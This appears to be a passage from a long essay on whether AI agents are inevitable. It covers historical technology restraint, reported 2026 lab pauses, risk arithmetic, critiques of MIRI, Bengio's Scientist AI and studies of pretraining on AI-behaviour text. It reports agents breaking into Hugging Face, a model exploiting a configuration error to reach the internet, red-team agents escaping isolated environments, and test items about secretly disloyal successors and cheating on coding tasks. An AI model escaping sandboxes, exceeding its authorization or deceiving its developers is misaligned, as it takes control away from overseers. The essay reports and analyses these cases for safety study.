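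Nuclear weapons fit their argument less well. A nuclear arsenal offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, yet most of the states that could build one haven't. Germany, Japan and South Korea rely on American protection, a kind of substitute that diplomats had to create. Sweden had no formal ally when it gave up its programme in the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as its government prepared to end apartheid and the threats on its borders receded. So competition does not force every capable state to acquire a decisive weapon.

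However, these states gave up nuclear weapons in a world where others already had them. Their restraint is evidence that people can limit how many states have a technology, but not that they can prevent it from existing. The inevitability claim is about whether anybody will build agents, so the example of nuclear weapons counts in its favour.

The "easy cases" reply also has a weakness, because Barnett and colleagues' rule rests on a handful of cases, though it may be correct. Very few technologies have offered a quick, overwhelming advantage with no substitute, and governments seriously tried to stop even fewer of these before anyone had built them.

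### Missing records, unfinished cases and costs

Decisions to hold back a technology can leave no trace. If a general rejects a proposed weapon, the only record may be a memo that is kept secret or thrown away, while a weapon that gets built may be preserved in a museum. Maas argues that this makes people underestimate how often restraint has happened. It also makes them misread the cases they do know about, because once everyone has dropped a technology, it is easy to assume that it would never have worked. AI companies probably add to the problem, since a firm that abandons a risky training method has little reason to tell its competitors.

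Other errors make restraint look more successful than it was. The commonest is to count "not yet" as "never". Nobody is known to have cloned a human in the 29 years since the announcement of Dolly's birth, but that is a short time in which to judge a permanent ban. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such situations. If something has lasted n years and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will last another m years is

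(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

For cloning, n is 29, so the chance that restraint lasts another 30 years is 30 ÷ 60, or 50%. The chance that it lasts another century is 30 ÷ 130, or about 23%. This calculation leaves out other things we know about cloning, including that dozens of countries ban it, so the true chances may be better. But 29 years of restraint is weak evidence about the next hundred.

People also credit deliberate choice when a technology was held back by its cost. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971 after protests about noise and pollution, and campaigners could fairly claim a victory. But Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which sold badly because it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a large ordinary jet. Airlines would probably have bought few American supersonic jets even without the protests.

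Several of Maas's cases have the same problem, in that the technology was abandoned at least partly for practical reasons. He attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s to a view of petrol cars as more masculine. That may have played a part, but petrol cars could also travel further, and Henry Ford soon made them much cheaper. Maas also counts the end of the American Strategic Computing programme as restraint, but the government stopped funding it because it didn't work.

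For nuclear power, cost and choice are hard to separate. Carnegie, a think tank, blames much of the US industry's trouble on construction delays and cost overruns, along with safety concerns and waste. In the 2000s, builders offered governments reactors for $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt of capacity, which was far below what anyone was achieving at the time, according to the Cato Institute's *Next Nuclear Renaissance*. But AI Impacts traces much of the cost to regulation. American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, partly because regulators changed the rules during construction.

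Holding a technology back can keep it expensive, and the expense can later look like the reason it was held back. If each doubling of total production cuts a product's cost by 20%, three doublings bring it down to 51% of the original and ten bring it down to 11%. If an industry has to stop after three doublings instead of ten, its product is nearly five times as expensive as it might have been, and a later government may reject it on price alone. Korzekwa thinks something like this happened to nuclear power. A delay can therefore come close to preventing a technology, even if the original ban doesn't last.

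Restraints on a technology can also loosen. Those on nuclear power, one of the best-known examples of a technology held back, are now weakening, partly because of AI. Only Italy, Germany and Taiwan have permanently closed all their working nuclear plants, according to doc.surf's *Nuclear power phase-out*. In June 2025 the World Bank lifted its decades-old ban on financing nuclear energy. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) describes how AI companies' demand for electricity has put pressure on American regulators to loosen their rules on reactors.

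### Where AI agents fit

AI agents share some features with technologies that people have held back. Training a leading model takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and only a few companies can afford it. AI has also had public accidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Korzekwa calls such events "warning shots" and notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite disasters from decades ago. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and again in 2011, the year of Fukushima, when 94% of voters rejected a plan for new reactors.

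Inspectors would have a harder time with AI than with nuclear power, though. They can recognise a reactor from the road, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same as one updating a search engine. In this respect AI resembles biological weapons, and an agreement that had no means of checking compliance could fail as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did.

The economic features mostly favour the defenders of inevitability. Maas thinks states and firms found it easier to abandon projects that needed many years of work with an uncertain reward and nothing to sell along the way. Nuclear-powered aircraft were one such project. AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next. A reader responding to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, similarly argued that politicians will find it harder to support strict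 rules for AI than for nuclear power, because a company can train and release an AI system within a year and might break even a few years later.

Heninger himself is more hopeful about restraint. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he argues that existing institutions have already achieved long pauses, and that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing the spread of something people already know how to make. This distinction matters for agents because a government could not recall the basic agent loop, any more than it could recall PGP, but it could still help prevent or delay more capable models that don't exist yet.

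Restrictions on deployment would probably slow AI less than they slowed nuclear power. An energy company learns to build reactors by building them for customers, but an AI company can learn by using its own agents internally to write code and run experiments. A law that only forbade sales might not affect that learning.

Fully autonomous agents should be easier to give up than agents in general, because an agent with limits is a good substitute, much as an ordinary jet is for Concorde. The incentive to break a ban on full autonomy would therefore be weaker than the incentive to build agents at all. But breaking the ban would be easy to hide, because an engineer could remove an agent's limits in private by editing a few lines of code, whereas people on the ground could hear Concorde.

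How much restraint is needed depends on the kind of danger. Korzekwa points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount people built, so a ban that halved the number of nuclear plants would remove about half the risk. If a single AI system could threaten the whole world, a restriction that worked as well as the best nuclear rules would still be inadequate. The security and privacy risks that concern Mitchell and colleagues mostly grow with the number of agents, so even a partly effective ban would reduce them.

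### The pauses of 2026

AI companies interrupted their own work several times in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its leading models for some research tasks. In an August post, it wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". That month it also announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

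Another pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents attack its own research systems. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that these agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their isolated environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It now trains its leading models without internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

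OpenAI also held back a finished product. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Less than two months later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is the first model OpenAI has released publicly with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development.

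In August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills. It had also paused for several weeks its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. It continued to release models in September, and by November OpenAI was comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

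These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop for a while, even during intense competition. OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue, and its rivals did not immediately take over the market. This counts against the view that competition makes all restraint impossible.

The pauses are much weaker evidence that companies could give up a kind of AI altogether. OpenAI always meant to resume, and it used the time to make its next models safer to train and sell. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes, but that didn't suggest that the world could give up airliners. The pauses also fit AI Impacts' criterion poorly, because much of the harm would have fallen on OpenAI itself. A company whose agents break into other firms' servers can expect lawsuits, and few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

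OpenAI does not seem to expect others to stop either. In August its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Some of that development produces open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Estimates of how far they trail the leading models vary with the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, and about four months is a reasonable working figure. OpenAI's 11-day pause was less than a tenth of that. If every company with a closed model stopped development for six months and the open-weight developers kept their pace, the open models would catch up after four months and finish two months ahead.

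Open-weight developers would probably slow down if the leading companies stopped, because they learn from those companies' methods and sometimes train on their models' answers. They also need advanced chips, which governments can restrict. But a pause of more than a few months would have to include open-weight developers, and many of the strongest are in China. It would also have to begin before they published a model with the dangerous ability, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

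## What the critique changes in the debate over how hard alignment is

If every AI company stopped work for six months and nobody did any safety research in the meantime, the agents they built afterwards would be as hard to align as the ones they had postponed. The pause would affect when people build agents, and perhaps whether they do, but not how likely the agents are to go wrong. Arguments about AI risk often run these questions together. A common one goes like this:

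1. Somebody will build fully autonomous agents.
2. Such agents will be hard to align.
3. So people must solve alignment.

Critics of inevitability attack the claim that somebody will build the agents. If they are right, the conclusion no longer follows, because people could avoid the danger by not building them. But their evidence about rival firms, Senate witnesses and default settings has no bearing on whether a fully autonomous agent would do what its owner intended, so a reader can accept all of it and still think the agent probably wouldn't.

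Some invented numbers show how the claims fit together. Suppose there is a 95% chance that somebody builds fully autonomous agents by 2035, and a 40% chance that alignment fails disastrously if they do. The overall chance of disaster is

0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38

If governments agree on restraint and cut the chance of building to 50%, it becomes

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20

Restraint has nearly halved the danger, although the agents are as hard to align as before. Researchers could have achieved about the same reduction by cutting the chance of failure from 40% to 21% while everyone kept building agents.

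Alignment research would still be worth funding after such an agreement, since a 20% chance of disaster is enormous, but it would be worth less. Research that lowers the chance of failure by 10 percentage points lowers overall risk by 9.5 points if agents are 95% likely, and by 5 points if they are 50% likely.

Restraint also reduces risk more if alignment is harder. Cutting the chance of building AI agents from 95% to 50% lowers the risk of building misaligned ones by 18 percentage points if alignment has a 40% chance of failing, but by only 4.5 points if it has a 10% chance. Critics who dismiss worries about alignment as science fiction therefore give up one of the best reasons for the restraint they say is possible, though they may have other reasons, such as protecting jobs or privacy.

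The calculation also assumes that restraint stops careful and careless developers equally. A treaty might stop the companies with large safety teams while a government carried on in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. If the chance of failure then rose to 60%, the overall risk would be 30% instead of 20%. If it rose to 76%, the treaty would not have reduced the overall risk at all.

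### Do people who warn of catastrophe think it is inevitable?

Some critics think the people who warn about AI are inevitabilists themselves. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev compare three manifestos, one from each of the groups they think dominate debates about AI risk. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, represents people who fear extinction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen, represents people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which calls for research that serves communities' needs and defends the choice not to build, represents scholars concerned with present harms.

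Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in the accounts of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. They call MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic", though they accept that it leaves governments a narrow window in which to act. They argue that Andreessen treats free markets as the only way to achieve prosperity, and that DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist.

The label doesn't fit MIRI's text well. MIRI puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%", but only if governments don't respond aggressively soon. One of the text's five main points is that "Catastrophe can be averted via a sufficiently aggressive policy response". MIRI asks for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until people know how to align it. As a first step, governments would create an "off switch", a way to shut down the most advanced projects. They would have to track the relevant chips,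 confine advanced work to a few monitored sites, and decide in advance who could order a shutdown.

Superintelligence can't kill anyone unless somebody builds it, so MIRI must think that without a halt the chance of building it is also above 90%. It must expect a much lower chance with a halt, or it would have no reason to ask for one. So in MIRI's view, superintelligence is not inevitable. MIRI is nearly certain, though, that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. Oldenburg and Papyshev seem to have mistaken MIRI's great confidence that alignment is hard for a belief that superintelligence is inevitable.

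The critics could have found better evidence. MIRI writes that alignment might take several generations of researchers, and that the world is extremely unlikely to have that long. In a 2022 April Fools' Day post that many readers took seriously, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. MIRI's chief executive told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the political will for an agreement to stop did not yet exist, according to the record on openparliament.ca. But these are gloomy forecasts about what people will do. The chief executive was asking the politicians to create the ability to stop, and said that an off switch need not end all AI development.

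MIRI's other work also assumes that governments can influence whether superintelligence is built. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares an international halt with three alternatives: a national project to gain sole control of advanced AI, light regulation like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. It finds the risks of all three alternatives unacceptable. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft terms for a halt that would still let people use current, safe AI.

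Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in so many texts partly because they count any text as determinist if it predicts a bad outcome unless people follow its recommendations. By that standard, a doctor who says that an untreated infection will kill the patient is a determinist. Their complaint that MIRI offers only one remedy is stronger. Someone who puts the chance of failure at 10% might prefer audits and licences to a worldwide ban. MIRI would reply that such measures are far too weak, and whether MIRI is right depends on how hard alignment is.

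O'Sullivan makes a similar charge about vocabulary. He describes a "manufacture of inevitability", in which people repeat a speculation until it looks like destiny. He argues that people who made "alignment" the central problem assumed that superhuman AI would exist and that the challenge was technical instead of political. Using the word requires neither assumption. An engineer can study how a proposed dam might burst without assuming that anyone will build it, and may do so to stop its construction. MIRI also treats the challenge as more than technical, describing the obstacles to a crash programme on alignment as partly "organizational and bureaucratic".

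The charge fits some companies better. O'Sullivan says their safety teams provide moral cover for rapid development, and a company can use the three-step argument as a reason to build: agents are coming, they will be dangerous, so the most responsible firm should get there first. Altman's 2015 email to Musk came close to this argument. MIRI starts from the same danger but concludes that nobody should build. O'Sullivan traces the idea of superintelligence from Yudkowsky and Bostrom to Altman and Musk, and accepts that business and politics distorted it along the way.

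Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that language models will lead to AGI, objects instead to the claim that AGI is imminent. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who announced that AGI was near gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. Someone can believe that AGI is two years away and that governments could still prevent it, but Marcus would say that announcing the date makes prevention harder. He may be right, although he offers no way to separate the effect of the warnings from that of products people wanted to buy. He also thinks society should work much harder on safety, because even 10 or 20 years is not much time.

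Academic writing on extinction from AI may be more vulnerable to the critique than MIRI's manifesto is. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found that few considered infrastructure, the power of large technology companies or society's ability to respond. Their search ended in September 2024 and left out blogs, books and commentaries, which they say dominate the debate, so it would have missed most of the campaign for a halt.

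Petr Jedlička makes the most careful version of the charge in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He examines two scenarios in which humanity gradually loses control as harms from AI accumulate. Both include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. For example, agents might take so many jobs that angry voters elect a government that restricts their use. A forecast that leaves out such reactions will overstate the danger. Correcting it would change estimates of how far agents spread and how much control people give them, but not of how often an agent does something its user never intended.

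### Four combinations

Yoshua Bengio also thinks that highly capable agents are dangerous and that people can decide whether to build them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses what to do if "society chooses to go ahead" with such agents. Other writers combine these two judgements differently.

| | Advanced AI will come whatever people do | People can still decide |
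|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard, and failure could be catastrophic | Vinge | MIRI; Bengio and colleagues |
| The risks are manageable | Barnett and colleagues | Narayanan and Kapoor |

Vinge's 1993 essay named human extinction as one possible result of the machines he expected. Barnett and colleagues don't argue that alignment is easy, but they could hardly expect the benefits of full automation to far outweigh the drawbacks if they thought alignment was likely to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor differ from Vinge on both inevitability and danger, since they reject determinism and trust market forces.

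People hold every combination of views on whether AI agents are inevitable and how hard alignment is, so a view on one doesn't commit anyone to a view on the other. A critic who persuades Vinge's followers that people can choose whether to build AI agents gives them a reason to join MIRI's campaign, without giving them a reason to stop worrying. The same argument might lead readers of Barnett and colleagues to Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

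The table can't show how common each combination is. The two judgements may well be correlated, since somebody who works on agents has a motive to believe both that agents are coming anyway and that they will be safe. The writers also have different systems in mind. Barnett and colleagues mean agents that replace workers, while MIRI means machines far more capable than any human.

### More time for research

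Alignment difficulty depends partly on the time available, so people who choose a slower pace may also make alignment easier. Suppose that the chance of failure is 40% if fully autonomous agents arrive in five years, and that each extra five years of research removes a quarter of the remaining chance. After ten extra years it would be

0.4 × 0.75² = 0.225

If there is still a 95% chance that somebody builds the agents, the overall risk is about 21%. That is almost as low as in the earlier example, where governments cut that chance to 50% and difficulty stayed the same.

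Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay agents but argue that nobody can do more. Even if they are right, a delay could remove nearly half the danger. Critics of inevitability therefore have to show that researchers would use the time well, but not that people could refuse agents for ever.

MIRI wants a long delay, but it also gives reasons to doubt that a short one would help much. Researchers usually make AI systems work by trying many approaches and correcting the failures. MIRI thinks that some of the worst problems will appear only in systems able to overpower people, when a single failure could be fatal. It compares testing weaker systems to watching somebody play a board game to judge whether they would abuse power. If most research during a delay consisted of such testing, every five years might remove only a twentieth of the remaining chance of failure. Ten years would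 then reduce it from 40% to 36%.

MIRI also doubts that money could make up for a shortage of time. A well-funded crash programme would need people who could recognise a bad proposal and were willing to reject it, even if that meant rejecting every proposal at first. MIRI thinks that there are too few such people, and that everyone in the programme would have strong incentives to exaggerate the promise of their own ideas.

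Short delays look more useful to people who expect failures to be visible and correctable. The flaws OpenAI fixed during its 11-day pause were of that kind, and such repairs make the next training run safer. But nobody learns from them how to give a superintelligent system the right goals, so MIRI would expect the pause to have hardly affected the difficulty it worries about.

### A different kind of system

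People can also build AI that is easier to align. Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals. The proposal is a research plan, so nobody yet knows how well it would work at the scale of the leading models.

Scientist AI would combine a world model, which would generate theories that could explain the data it had seen, with an inference machine, which would use those theories to answer questions. Today's language models learn to imitate what people write. If many posts on a website claim that a herb cures colds, such a model learns to produce more posts like them. Scientist AI would treat the posts as evidence that people make this claim, and consider explanations such as a real cure, a common mistake or an advertising campaign.

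It would also keep several theories in play and weigh each by how probable it is. For a question about harm, the standard formula is

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose an office agent proposes to delete 10,000 files that look like duplicates. One theory, with a probability of 70%, is that they really are duplicates, in which case deleting them has a 1% chance of causing a serious loss. The other, with a probability of 30%, is that some of them are the only copies, and the chance of a serious loss is 20%. The overall chance is

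0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.067

or 6.7%. If the firm tolerates no more than 2%, Scientist AI would block the deletion. A system that simply adopted the likelier theory would report a risk of 1% and let the agent go ahead.

Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for Scientist AI. It could check another system's actions in this way, help human scientists with their research, and help people work out how to build superintelligence more safely. The first use would be valuable even if AI agents turned out to be inevitable.

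Bengio and colleagues want several safeguards to keep the system from acquiring goals of its own. Developers would give it a training objective that does not depend on anything the system causes in the real world. The objective would have a single best solution, and more computing power would bring the system closer to it. By contrast, the researchers say, current models tend to become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

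Another safeguard is meant to prevent self-fulfilling predictions. Publishing an election forecast might change the result, so a system rewarded for accuracy could learn to choose forecasts that bring about the results they predict. Scientist AI would instead answer as though it did not exist or could not affect anything, so its forecast would describe an election in which nobody had read it.

The main objection is that somebody could easily turn Scientist AI into an agent. Bengio and colleagues say that a chess-playing program has a goal, because it prefers winning to losing, while one that only classifies things does not. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's post of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* replies that he could train a program to classify chess moves by quality. As soon as somebody plays the move it rates highest, the program is playing chess, though nothing inside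 it has changed.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* adds that people might build an agent because the system advised it. For example, someone who asked how to cure cancer might get a list of steps that included making an agent to do it. The essay also questions whether a system that cannot model itself could predict a world that contains it.

These objections show that a harmless design can't guarantee harmless use. They give less reason to think that Scientist AI would leave alignment as hard as before. With the chess classifier, a programmer decides that the program should play the best move, and can add a rule against certain moves. An agent that learned to persist through years of trial and error, by contrast, may have goals that nobody wrote down. If Scientist AI really had no goals of its own, somebody who made an agent from it could still choose a bad goal, but would at least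 know where the goal came from.

Bengio himself now presents the design as a way to make agents. His April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), already described it as a possible path towards safe agents. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on major global problems, he said new research had extended the design and that he believed the same honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its "safety guarantees". This answers the commercial objection that customers want agents. It also makes the outcome depend less on whether people can do without agents and more on which kind they build.

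Critics in Wiblin's account doubt that the approach would be as technically sound in practice as Bengio hopes. They also fear that it will arrive too late, because the leading models advance so quickly and cost so much to match. This second objection is partly a prediction about what companies will choose to fund, so it could come true because investors believe it. The technical doubt would remain even if investors were optimistic, because there is still no evidence that the design works.

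### What models learn from writing about AI

Talk about AI might also affect alignment directly, because language models are trained on it. If a model is trained on thousands of stories in which AI systems deceive people, it may learn that AI assistants deceive people. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Predictions about AI behaviour would then help cause that behaviour, whether or not they influenced investors.

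Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading models have. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words, and the data differed mainly in its content about AI. One model's data was ordinary web text, and another's was web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two models trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

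The synthetic documents included mock news articles, research papers, lectures and film plots. Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, a model designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals, or make it appear faithful while being loyal to the old model's preferences. Most of the synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, so the researchers set aside the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would carry over to them.

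| What the model read about AI | Misaligned answers, situations like those in the documents | Misaligned answers, situations kept aside |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out questions. The bad examples added only 6 percentage points, and nothing on the held-out questions. The good examples may have worked better because many of them describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, so the model learns about the temptation as well as the right answer.

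Part of the effect survived the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When Tice and colleagues told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary text. The model trained with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Using the good examples only in the last 1% of the initial training worked nearly as well as using them throughout, and average scores on seven tests of ability fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

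These results do not show that MIRI should stop publishing warnings, and they are a much better argument for adding good examples. The filter removed neutral writing about AI along with the alarming kind, so it is unclear which made the difference. Adding stories of misbehaviour had a small effect, which disappeared or reversed in the harder comparisons. None of the four models was used to test the effect of essays that call agents inevitable.

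Tice and colleagues also point out that choosing between two written answers is a simple test. Their models were too weak to carry out long tasks with tools, so the study measured the models' stated choices, which may differ from what an agent does. They had the resources for only one training run per version, and they didn't use the reinforcement learning now common at leading companies.

In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI tried the idea on a stronger model, one the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that they trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents, another on as many bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training that might hide the difference between them.

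On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps between them. On more realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about AI behaving well and the copy trained on documents about AI behaving badly did about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the averages for all three were too close to tell apart. OpenAI's researchers suggest that whether a model is trained on text about alignment at all may matter more than whether the AI in that text behaves well.

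They used about 340 million tokens of documents and think this may have been too few. That can't be the whole explanation, because Tice and colleagues got a large effect by adding about 500 million late in training, although in a smaller model. The reinforcement learning and the more demanding tests probably account for much of the difference. So there is good evidence that writing about AI can change a small model's answers, but little evidence so far that it makes a capable agent easier or harder to align.

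### Agency that nobody asked for

MIRI argues that capable systems will behave in goal-directed ways whatever people call them, because a system can't finish a long project unless it persists when its plans fail. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which keeps trying to win but changes its strategy as soon as an opponent interferes.

If MIRI is right, criticising how people talk about agents cannot stop a model from working around obstacles that nobody told it to work around. A company could withdraw every advertisement that calls agents inevitable, describe its product as a tool, and still find that the product does this. Persuading the company's directors that they had a choice about agents would not change what their model had already learned.

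Stockfish also raises some doubt about how dangerous the behaviour would be. It persists only on the chessboard and doesn't try to protect its power supply. MIRI fears systems that are as persistent as Stockfish and also understand the wider world. How far persistence in programming tasks would extend to resisting a shutdown is a question about alignment difficulty, and researchers will have to study models to answer it.

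But MIRI's argument begins with a decision by the leading companies, which it says "are explicitly trying to achieve goal-oriented behavior in their models" because such behaviour is useful to customers. People at those companies choose whether to start a training run, even if they may be unable to choose what it produces. OpenAI's delay of its largest planned run showed that managers can choose to postpone even a run of that size.
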